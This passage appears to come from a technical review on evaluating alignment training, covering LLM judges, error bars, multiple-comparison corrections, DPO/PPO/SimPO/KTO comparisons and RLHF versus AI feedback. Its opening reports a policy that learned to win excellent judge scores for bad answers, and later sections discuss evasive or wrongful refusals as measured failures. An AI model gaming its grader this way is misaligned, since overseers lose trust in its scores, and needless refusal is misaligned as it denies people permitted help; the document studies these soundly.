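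The small judges' agreement with the reference judge didn't predict the results of training against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the policy trained against the larger judge ended with poor scores from the reference judge, while the policy trained against the smaller one ended with excellent scores for bad answers. Testing a judge on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that it will be reliable on answers that training has shaped to score well with it. Debate training carries the same risk, so someone has to read a random sample of the winning answers.

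### Checking the judge against people

A sample of human labels shows how often the judge is right. Raw agreement overstates this, because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. In the study by Norman and colleagues, judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

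When comparing two methods, it matters more that the judge makes the same errors on both than that it makes few errors overall. Suppose methods A and B each give harmful answers 10% of the time. The judge catches all of these, but also wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless answers and 10% of B's. It then records harm rates of 11.8% for A and 19% for B, so A looks much safer even though the two are equally safe.

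*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compares ways to fine-tune a model to behave well in scenario tests. A validation check showed that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged one kind of misbehaviour about twice as often as it should have, and that the size of the error varied between methods. All the reported results use a different grader.

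Scores also drifted between test sessions. In one comparison, a gap of 0.083 in the misbehaviour rate shrank to 0.002 when de la Fuente and Conmy measured the methods in the same session. They now test models in the same session where they can. Otherwise, they measure the untrained base model again in each batch and combine batches only if its score matches earlier ones. If any call to the grader fails, their software reports no rate, because treating missing grades as good behaviour would make a model look safer.

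Human labels can also correct the judge's score. People label a random sample of a method's answers, the judge scores both that sample and the full set, and the corrected score is

human average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on the full set − judge's average on the sample).

Suppose people rate 62% of the sample as good, while the judge rates 70% of the sample and 68% of the full set as good. With λ = 1, the corrected score is 60%. A poor judge gets a smaller λ, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the confidence interval should reflect the limited size of both the test set and the labelled sample.

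Each method needs its own labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw scores from two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models widened this false gap to 22 and 33 points. The formula above, with separate samples, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimates of 13 to 15 points were too large. Both judges were so poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones that no correction fully worked, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases.

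### Whether debating judges score better

AI judges that argue with one another might catch errors that a single judge misses. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HAJailBench, its set of 11,100 answers to jailbreak attempts with human safety labels. Copies of one model played a critic who looked for safety violations, a defender who disputed the critic's claims and a judge who decided.

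| Scorer | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round of debate | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o judging alone | 0.759 |

Debate clearly helped the smaller model, and most of the gain came in the first round. Even with debate, the smaller model did not beat GPT-4o, a stronger single judge from 2024, but it cost less than half as much per answer. Using several agents was not enough by itself to improve the score. JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent system running on the same Qwen model, scored 0.555, slightly below the version with no debate.

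Three rounds of debate cost more than three times as much as no debate, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether polling the single judge several times would have worked as well. The labelling may also have favoured GPT-4o a little, because people rechecked answers where its score, another model's and the first human score differed widely. It is reasonable to conclude that debate can make a cheap safety judge more accurate, but all the debaters were copies of one model, so debate does not replace using a second model family.

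### Sampling error

A perfect judge would still see only a sample of possible prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as random draws from a much larger population. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons without ties, the standard error and the 95% interval are

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ), and p ± 1.96 · SE.

If method A wins 52% of 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.6% to 56.4%. That includes 50%, so the test has not shown which method is better.

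Researchers should choose the sample size before the test. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is about

n = [ ( 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √( p(1 − p) ) ) / (p − 0.5) ]².

A true win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 comparisons to detect, 55% takes about 780, and 60% takes about 190. With only 500 comparisons, a true win rate of 52% would come out as significant about one time in seven. Those significant results would overstate A's advantage, because A's observed win rate has to reach about 54.4% to count as significant.

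A head-to-head win rate already compares the methods prompt by prompt. When a judge scores each method separately, the analysis should still pair the scores by prompt, because some prompts are harder for every model. Suppose A gives harmless answers to 80% of 500 prompts and B to 76%. If the analysis treats the scores as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from −1.1 to 9.1. If it pairs them and their correlation across prompts is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6, which excludes zero. Pairing requires no extra data, and Miller recommends it wherever practicable.

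### Prompts, repeated answers and seeds

The formula for the standard error assumes independent prompts, but ten paraphrases of one question, or 20 runs of one scenario, are not independent. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to cutting the sample to about a ninth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. The correct intervals would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

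Sampling several answers to each prompt averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in the choice of prompts. In an example of Miller's, going from one answer per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Training adds variation of its own. A run with a different seed produces a somewhat different model, so a comparison of two trained models is not yet a comparison of two methods. The variance of a method's average score is roughly

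(variance between seeds) / (number of seeds) + (variance between prompts) / (number of prompts).

Testing on more prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts, but not the variation between training runs. De la Fuente and Conmy trained one recipe with three seeds, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, was 68.7% plus or minus 2.5 points. If 2.5 points is the standard deviation, the gap between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A 6-point gap between two recipes with one run each could then plausibly be due to chance. This matters most when comparing learning algorithms that perform about equally well.

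### Many comparisons

A results table with five methods and four benchmarks allows dozens of comparisons. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Soumik ran 20 tests of whether a remedy made a judge more accurate, and five had p-values below 0.05: two below 0.0001, then 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011. The first three pass, but 0.004 exceeds 0.05/17, or about 0.0029, so neither it nor 0.011 counts as significant.

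The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant, and all five of Soumik's results would pass it. It is suitable for finding promising methods, but Holm's is a better fit for a final claim that one method beats another.

Either correction works only if it covers every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all pairs of models, not just those a user wants to report. Abandoned recipes, extra benchmarks and intermediate versions of a model also count if the researchers chose the winner from among them.

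### A checklist for reading a results table

1. Find the judge's name and version. Check whether its family supplied ratings or example answers for any of the methods.
2. Look for verdicts in both orders, and for the share of pairs that became ties.
3. Compare the average length of the methods' answers. If they differ a lot, look for a length-controlled result next to the raw one.
4. Look for human labels on each method's answers, with kappa or separate error rates.
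5. Check that the same grader scored every row in the same session. Distrust a row copied from another paper unless both papers report similar scores for the same base model.
6. Count independent prompts, not answers. If the table has no error bars, the 95% margin for a rate near 50% is about 98/√n percentage points.
7. Look for an interval on the difference between two methods. Separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.
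8. Count the training runs per method. With one run each, the result is about two particular models.
9. Count the comparisons, including any the researchers ran but left out, and look for a correction.
10. Read some of the winning method's answers, chosen at random.

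## Comparing learning algorithms on the same data

PPO, DPO and GRPO can all start from the same model and learn from the same preferences, so a researcher can change the algorithm without changing the source of the feedback. This is rarely possible when comparing whole training recipes. Published rankings of the algorithms still contradict one another, largely because each algorithm responds differently to the starting model, the data and the settings.

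### The dispute over DPO and PPO

After DPO appeared in 2023, it produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial chatbots relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, traced part of this mismatch to weak versions of PPO. After SFT, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. Further training with a basic version of PPO and a batch size of 64 reduced that to 18.0%. The figure rose to 44.4% when they normalised the learning signals, enlarged the batch and let the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the policy.

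DPO was just as sensitive to its starting point and data. An ordinary SFT model trained with DPO on safety preferences gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, but made the model less helpful. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs reached 99.9%. The safety gap between the two algorithms therefore ranged from 44 points to almost none, depending on the starting model and the training data.

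In a tighter comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 2.5 behind on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from one dataset, a collection of users' votes on chatbots, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Across the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on safety.

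### What to hold equal

| Condition | What a fair comparison requires |
|---|---|
| Base model | The same model and size, with the same parts of it open to training |
| Starting checkpoint | The same SFT model for every algorithm |
| Preference data | The same prompts and preferences; the reward model for PPO or GRPO learns from the pairs that DPO uses |
| Tuning effort | The same number of trials, over ranges that suit each algorithm, with the choice made on held-out prompts |
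| Compute | The same GPU-hours, or a report of each score with its cost |
| Seeds | Several training runs per algorithm at its chosen settings |
| Answer format | The same prompt template, sampling temperature, length limit and rule for extracting answers |

Equal tuning effort doesn't mean identical settings. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, leaves the starting model out of the loss and compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two answers:

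Loss = −E[ log σ( β · a(y⁺) − β · a(y⁻) − γ ) ],

where a(y) is that average and γ is a target margin. Because a(y) is an average and not a sum, beta needs a different scale from DPO's. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, searched betas of 2.0 to 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5 for SimPO and 0.05 for DPO. Giving both algorithms a beta of 0.1 would look equal on paper and handicap SimPO.

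The best range to search also depends on the model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched DPO betas of 0.03 to 0.3 for Mistral 7B but 0.01 to 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. It tried three betas per model for DPO, but 15 combinations of three betas and five margins at each learning rate for SimPO. An algorithm tested with more settings is more likely to score highest by luck. If every setting were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 15 runs would score about 1.8 points higher on average than the best of three.

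Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds, on prompts that weren't used to choose them, removes this advantage. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) took the second of these precautions by choosing settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO based on their win rates on held-out prompts, without using the final test scores.

Algorithms trained on the same data can also need different amounts of compute. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, puts the compute for PPO at four to eight times that of usual training. A developer with a fixed budget could use DPO instead and spend the difference on tuning it or collecting better pairs, so the best algorithm for a given dataset can differ from the best one for a given budget.

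### Rankings across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares post-training algorithms using OXRL, a software framework in which 51 algorithms share the same code for loading models, handling data and scoring. The study's roughly 240 training runs took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. The main comparison used eight algorithms to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, all at the same learning rate.

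The training data came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The algorithms were SFT, DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and three versions of GRPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The results below show the percentage of 1,319 test problems each model got right, and include only the best version of GRPO, SGRPO.

| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
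|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO went from last in this table at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. SFT was the best of the offline methods (those that learn from a fixed set of answers) at the smaller size and the worst at the larger one. Li calls this a complete inversion, though IPO and KTO kept their relative order. SGRPO, which ranked first at 1.5 billion parameters, has no 7-billion result because it needed two GPUs per run. At the smaller size, it used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO.

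The algorithms trained on the same problems but used different answers. SFT imitated the dataset's own solutions, the preference methods used pairs of answers that the model had generated, and SGRPO trained on newly generated answers. The gap between SFT and DPO therefore reflects differences in both algorithm and data.

The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which reduces computing requirements by training small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO at 3 billion parameters with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the scores differed by no more than 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, but ruling it out would require full fine-tuning at 7 billion.

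The results at 7 billion parameters are less well replicated across seeds than the paper's table suggests. Li found that the software had not passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, so runs that were meant to differ were identical. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, where each score in effect comes from a single run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is about 1.4 standard errors, counting only the error from sampling test problems and without pairing answers by problem. Two properly seeded DPO runs at 3 billion differed by 4 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is harder to attribute to chance.

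SimPO's settings may explain part of its low scores in the smaller models. Li lists a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. These values set a target gap of γ/β = 5 in average log-probability, which a model meets when a typical token of the preferred answer is about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. With a beta of 2 and the same γ, the required ratio would be about 1.3. SimPO still did well at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so they can't fully explain the low scores, but those scores are weak evidence against a well-tuned SimPO.

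### How answer format changes the ranking

Before any further training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.69% under strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, and 62.93% under flexible extraction, which looks for a number however the answer is laid out. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% in the original run but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO had much the same effect. Judged by strict scores alone, both methods would seem to have improved the model, though they had probably made it worse at getting the answer.

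At 7 billion parameters, the choice of rule changes the winner.

| Algorithm | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible extraction, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth, and the spread halves from 9.4 points to 4.7. Li attributes SimPO's strict score to unusually good formatting. However, an answer that passes the strict rule should normally pass the flexible one too. SimPO's flexible score may be lower because the model kept writing after its answer and the rule picked up a later number, in which case the flexible ranking would place SimPO too low. Confirming this would require reading the answers.

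The differences nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The methods also ranked differently on MATH, but this is probably noise, because with 5,000 problems each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models differed by 0.47 points on average and stayed within 0.3 points of the original model.

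Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mainly affects results on the task used for training. Another explanation is that brief training on one narrow dataset barely changed anything else, regardless of the algorithm. Alignment training normally covers a wide range of requests and is meant to change behaviour on all of them, so its effects could spread much further.

### Twenty variants of DPO

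Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. After correction for multiple comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the preferred answer, had the highest average, at 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. That difference had a p-value of 0.013, which missed the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

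The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points, so it does not show that the variants are all equivalent. Scores typically varied between seeds by about 2 points, so with five seeds a variant needed an observed lead of roughly 6 points to count as significant. Li's claim of 80% power to detect a 1-point effect is far too optimistic. Twelve of the methods also ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, which is unexplained and hard to reconcile with the varying test scores that the paper lists for every method. The experiment still gives little reason to expect a large gain from a new loss function on this task.

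All of these runs trained models on mathematics problems, and none tested honesty, harmlessness or judgement on a disputed question.

### Safety, factuality and brevity

In a 2026 EACL workshop paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues tested qualities closer to alignment. They started with one SFT version of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mix of instruction data and safety preferences. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare the answers with reference answers.

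The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from outside the training datasets. Proactivity means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. The safety score combines harmlessness with the rates of harmful compliance and wrongful refusal.

| Method | Safety | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
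| PPO | 86.2 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 91.7 | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 80.3 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 71.2 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

DPO scored highest on safety and proactivity. Its long answers left room to offer alternatives but greatly lowered its conciseness score. PPO was nearly as safe and much briefer, but Janiak and colleagues note that an earlier PPO model, trained without the safety data, tended strongly towards long answers, so brevity is not a fixed property of PPO. The gap between DPO and KTO on factuality is too small to be meaningful with 805 prompts. The SFT model was trained without safety data, so its low safety score is weak evidence about SFT as a method.

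The measurement has weaknesses too. People agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts but only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts, and both figures come from answers by four models outside the comparison. The researchers report tuning only PPO's KL penalty, to prevent false refusals, and list one configuration for each of the other algorithms. They computed confidence intervals by resampling prompts, which leaves out variation between training runs.

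The safety ranking differed on a second model. LLaMA-7B gave harmful answers to 11.0% of the requests in one outside test after training with DPO, 28.6% with KTO and 41.6% with ORPO. For Qwen2, the figures were 42.4%, 16.9% and 47.6%. DPO and KTO changed places, although the paper describes its trade-offs as consistent across the two models. The Qwen2 results don't include PPO, so its strong safety score comes from only one model.

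### Performance on unfamiliar topics

A deployed model will receive requests unlike its training data. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared SFT and five preference algorithms (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO) by training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one kind of material and testing them on another. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on summarising news, those trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and those trained to refuse cybercrime requests were tested on refusing violent ones.

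Karouzos and colleagues' main result is the gap between a model's win rates on familiar and unfamiliar material. For Llama's summaries, the gap was 31.8 points with DPO and 3.8 with GRPO, which they take as a sign that GRPO avoids over-specialising. The win rates themselves support a different interpretation.

| Algorithm | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
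| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO did about equally well on news. DPO has the largest gap because it did much better on Reddit posts, and PPO has a negative gap because its Reddit score fell below that of the SFT model it started from. On OLMo, GRPO instead had a larger gap (8.3) than DPO (1.0). A gap can shrink because a model got worse at the familiar task, so it should always appear next to both scores.

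New data had a larger effect than switching between these three algorithms. The researchers had a stronger model write answers to news prompts and used these as the preferred answers in training. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%, and SFT, KTO, ORPO and GRPO all scored between 80% and 84% with the same kind of data. The summaries also became more repetitive with SFT and the offline preference methods, where semantic diversity (higher means more varied) fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO kept 0.22 and 0.25.

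KTO again did better than DPO on safety with the newer model. After training directly on cybercrime preferences, without SFT first, OLMo answered 76.5% of violent requests safely with KTO and 58.1% with DPO. ORPO scored between 39% and 43% without the stronger model's answers, below the untrained model's 48.2%.

An SFT model trained on those answers scored 95.6% on safety. Training it further on the same answers with DPO cut the score to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. Karouzos and colleagues suspect DPO's contrastive loss caused the drop, but DPO's learning rate was also 12.5 times KTO's. ORPO used the same learning rate as DPO without a similar drop, perhaps because its loss keeps imitating the preferred answers. The test didn't check whether models refused requests they should have answered.

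### Choosing an algorithm for alignment

ORPO had the highest average of Li's 20 methods on mathematics, but it was the least safe of the preference methods on both models that Janiak and colleagues tested and on OLMo. An algorithm's rank on mathematics is therefore a poor reason to choose it for alignment. Whether KTO or DPO was safer depended on the model. The results on diversity were more consistent. Preference training tended to make answers more alike in meaning than SFT did, although ORPO was an exception in Janiak and colleagues' tests.

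Checking the preference data is usually a better first step than looking for a new loss function. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO settings fixed and changed only the dataset. A Llama model's score on a truthfulness test ranged from 47.4 to 56.8 across five public datasets. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one in 20% to 30% of pairs. Some of these mismatches will be the reward model's errors, but reading a sample of them is a good way to start checking the data.

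The algorithm can still matter a lot for safety. Janiak and colleagues trained models on the same preference data with different algorithms, and their safety scores ranged from 71 to 92. That spread is far larger than the average difference of 0.7 points between PPO and DPO in Ivison and colleagues' tests, though uneven tuning may account for some of it. A developer who cares about safety should therefore test at least two algorithms on their own model and data.

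DPO is a sensible baseline because it takes little compute and has few settings to tune. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most users, saying it consistently beats DPO. Li's results at the smaller sizes don't fit that claim, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's beta and γ are hard to set. SimPO is worth trying if there is time to tune both. PPO or GRPO makes more sense when the fixed pairs cover the expected requests poorly and the reward model is good enough to score new answers.

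A small trial at the intended model size is affordable. Based on Li's figures for a 7-billion-parameter model, a DPO run takes about 6 GPU-hours and a KTO run about 7.7. Trying six settings for each algorithm, then retraining the best setting of each with three new seeds, would take 18 runs and about 123 GPU-hours, or roughly $370 at $3 an hour. Longer answers and larger datasets would cost more. Developers should choose the settings on held-out prompts, then use the retrained models to compare harmful compliance, wrongful refusals and answer length. If the algorithms differ no more than the seeds do, the cheaper algorithm is the better choice.

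## Comparing human feedback with AI feedback and written principles

Human and AI feedback are harder to compare than learning algorithms. Researchers can test different algorithms on the same preference labels, but people and AI models rarely judge the same answers under the same instructions. The claim that AI feedback matches or beats human feedback goes back mainly to two early experiments, one by Anthropic in 2022 and one by Google in 2023. Google's experiment gives fair evidence that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback on two ordinary tasks. Neither experiment shows that written principles are a better source of values than human raters, and both used models that are now several generations old.

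### Anthropic's first comparison

Bai and colleagues compared several kinds of model with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers used the workers' 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness to calculate Elo ratings for 24 versions of the models.

| Model | Helpfulness training | Harmlessness training | Result |
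|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful RLHF | Human labels | None | More helpful and more harmful than the RLHF model below |
| Helpful and harmless RLHF | Human labels | Human labels | Less harmful than helpful RLHF |
| Critique and revision only | Imitation of the helpful model | Imitation of revised answers | Less helpful than both RLHF models, with harmlessness between them |
| Full Constitutional AI | Human labels | AI labels | More harmless than all of the above |
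| The same, with written reasoning before each AI label | Human labels | AI labels | Slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful again |

The paper reports the ratings only in charts, which show the constitutional models as less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness, so the experiment compares a mixture of human and AI feedback with human feedback alone.

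The two sides also had different starting models, and their reward models learned from different prompts and answers. The final raters came from a different company from the people who had supplied the older human labels, and they penalised the evasive refusals that those earlier labellers had probably rewarded.

One result suggests the change of standard mattered. Late in training, the helpful and harmless RLHF model lost harmlessness Elo. Bai and colleagues suspect it was becoming more evasive, not more harmful. They also had a separate model predict how harmful people would rate each answer, from 0 to 4, on 64 hand-picked prompts. By that measure, the same RLHF model kept getting less harmful. The scale may be poorly calibrated, but the disagreement between the two measures means the Elo gap partly measures how well each model explained its refusals.

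### Google's test on the same answer pairs

Lee and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of the labeller. They took existing datasets in which people had chosen between two answers, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, choose between the same answers. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, then used each to train a copy of the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. New human raters ranked the trained models' answers without ties, or marked each answer as harmless or harmful.

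| Result | Raw | Adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF's win rate against RLHF, summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF's win rate against RLHF, helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless rate, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless rate, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless rate, SFT | 64% | 64% |

RLAIF summaries beat the SFT model's 71% of the time, and RLHF summaries did so 73% of the time. Both methods' summaries were about a quarter longer than the SFT model's, and adjusting for length cut the win rates to 59% and 61%. Length hardly affected the comparison between the two methods, because their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters.

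A win rate near 50% is limited evidence that the two methods are equal. The study collected about 2,000 rated items in total. If a third of them went to one head-to-head comparison, the 95% margin of error would be nearly 4 percentage points either way, so either method could have a modest advantage that the study didn't detect.

RLAIF's 12-point lead on harmlessness is too large to dismiss as noise, but its cause is unclear. Human labels that favored evasive answers can't explain it, because this measure counts a refusal as harmless. For the same reason, the RLAIF model may have scored well partly by refusing more. Lee and colleagues report only the harmless rate for this task and give no count of wrongful refusals.

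### What differed besides the labeller

The human and AI labels in Google's experiment differed in form, even though they covered the same answer pairs. Human labellers chose one answer from each pair, while the AI labeller gave each answer a probability, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other, averaged over both orders of presentation. Bai and colleagues had found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing AI labels when the labeller did not reason in writing first. Some of RLAIF's success may therefore come from the form of the labels.

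The human raters had also followed different instructions from the AI labeller. They used the original datasets' guidelines, while the AI labeller got new prompts that Lee and colleagues had tuned to make its labels agree with people's. For harmlessness, the prompt included two worked examples.

Human labels are also noisy. In earlier research, raters of the summary data agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and make independent errors at the same rate, each picks the better answer about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of three such raters does so about 94% of the time. An AI labeller could therefore outperform a single human rater just by being more consistent.

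Lee and colleagues compared those agreement figures with their AI labeller's 78% agreement with people and concluded that the labeller did well. However, they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. Those pairs are easier, so the comparison overstates the AI's performance.

A model can improve from AI feedback without absorbing a better model's knowledge, though a stronger labeller probably helps. When Lee and colleagues replaced a labeller much larger than the model in training with one of the same size, the trained model's win rate over SFT on summaries fell only from 71% to 68%, which was not a significant drop. In direct RLAIF, where the AI rater's score is the reward, a model rated by an identical copy of itself improved at helpful dialogue, winning 66% of comparisons with its earlier version.

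Reward models trained on AI labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting held-out human choices on all three tasks, by 2 to 8 points, yet new raters judged the policies trained with them to be as good or better. A reward model's accuracy on existing human labels is therefore a poor substitute for training the policy and asking people to judge it.

### Newer tests

Several newer studies measure only that substitute. *RLTHF*, a 2025 paper on targeted human feedback, had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini label two of the datasets that Google had used, and measured their accuracy against human choices. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 and 5.6 points behind GPT-4o. After people relabelled a targeted 10% of the pairs, the gap fell to 0.4 points on one dataset and closed on the other. Relabelling pairs at random helped only slightly. Lee and colleagues combined full sets of human and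 AI labels for summaries and found no gain over human labels alone, so it seems to matter which pairs people check.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also supports dividing the work between humans and AI. On its two measures of label quality, AI labels alone scored 75% and 63%, human labels alone 81% and 76%, and AI labels with human curation 87% and 77%.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) is closer to the same-pairs design. A model with only 125 million parameters labelled Anthropic's preference data, and a model ten times larger was trained on the labels. A reference reward model scored the larger model's harmlessness at 67.4 with the AI labels and 66.2 with human ones. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident raised the score to 72.3. A model that small is very unlikely to have better judgement than people, so it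 probably smoothed out inconsistencies in the human labels, and selecting by confidence probably kept the clear cases.

Constitutional AI is harder to reproduce on a small open model. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B, using about 5,000 preference labels from GPT-4o and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score on a general conversation test also fell, by 9.8%, and it began repeating polite closing lines.

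Zhang infers that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment tested only one model size, which can't establish that. Zhang also traced the repetition to emojis in the revised answers, which a data filter could remove. The experiment had no human-feedback group, so it can't show whether human labels would have done better. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a finding that basic RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct.

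### A cleaner experiment

AI feedback and written principles are separate changes, and a good experiment would vary them separately.

| | Ordinary rating instructions | Written principles |
|---|---|---|
| **People label the pairs** | Standard RLHF | People applying a constitution |
| **An AI model labels the pairs** | Plain RLAIF | Constitutional feedback |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the labeller, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the text. Anthropic's experiment changed both at once, moving from the top left to the bottom right. Running all four arms could also show whether principles help AI labellers more than human ones.

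1. Take one SFT model and one set of prompts, and sample two answers to each prompt. Every arm labels the same pairs. If one labeller can't decide on a pair, drop it from every arm.
2. Within each column, give people and the AI model the same text and the same worked examples.
3. Collect the same number of votes per pair and record them in the same form, such as the share of votes for each answer.
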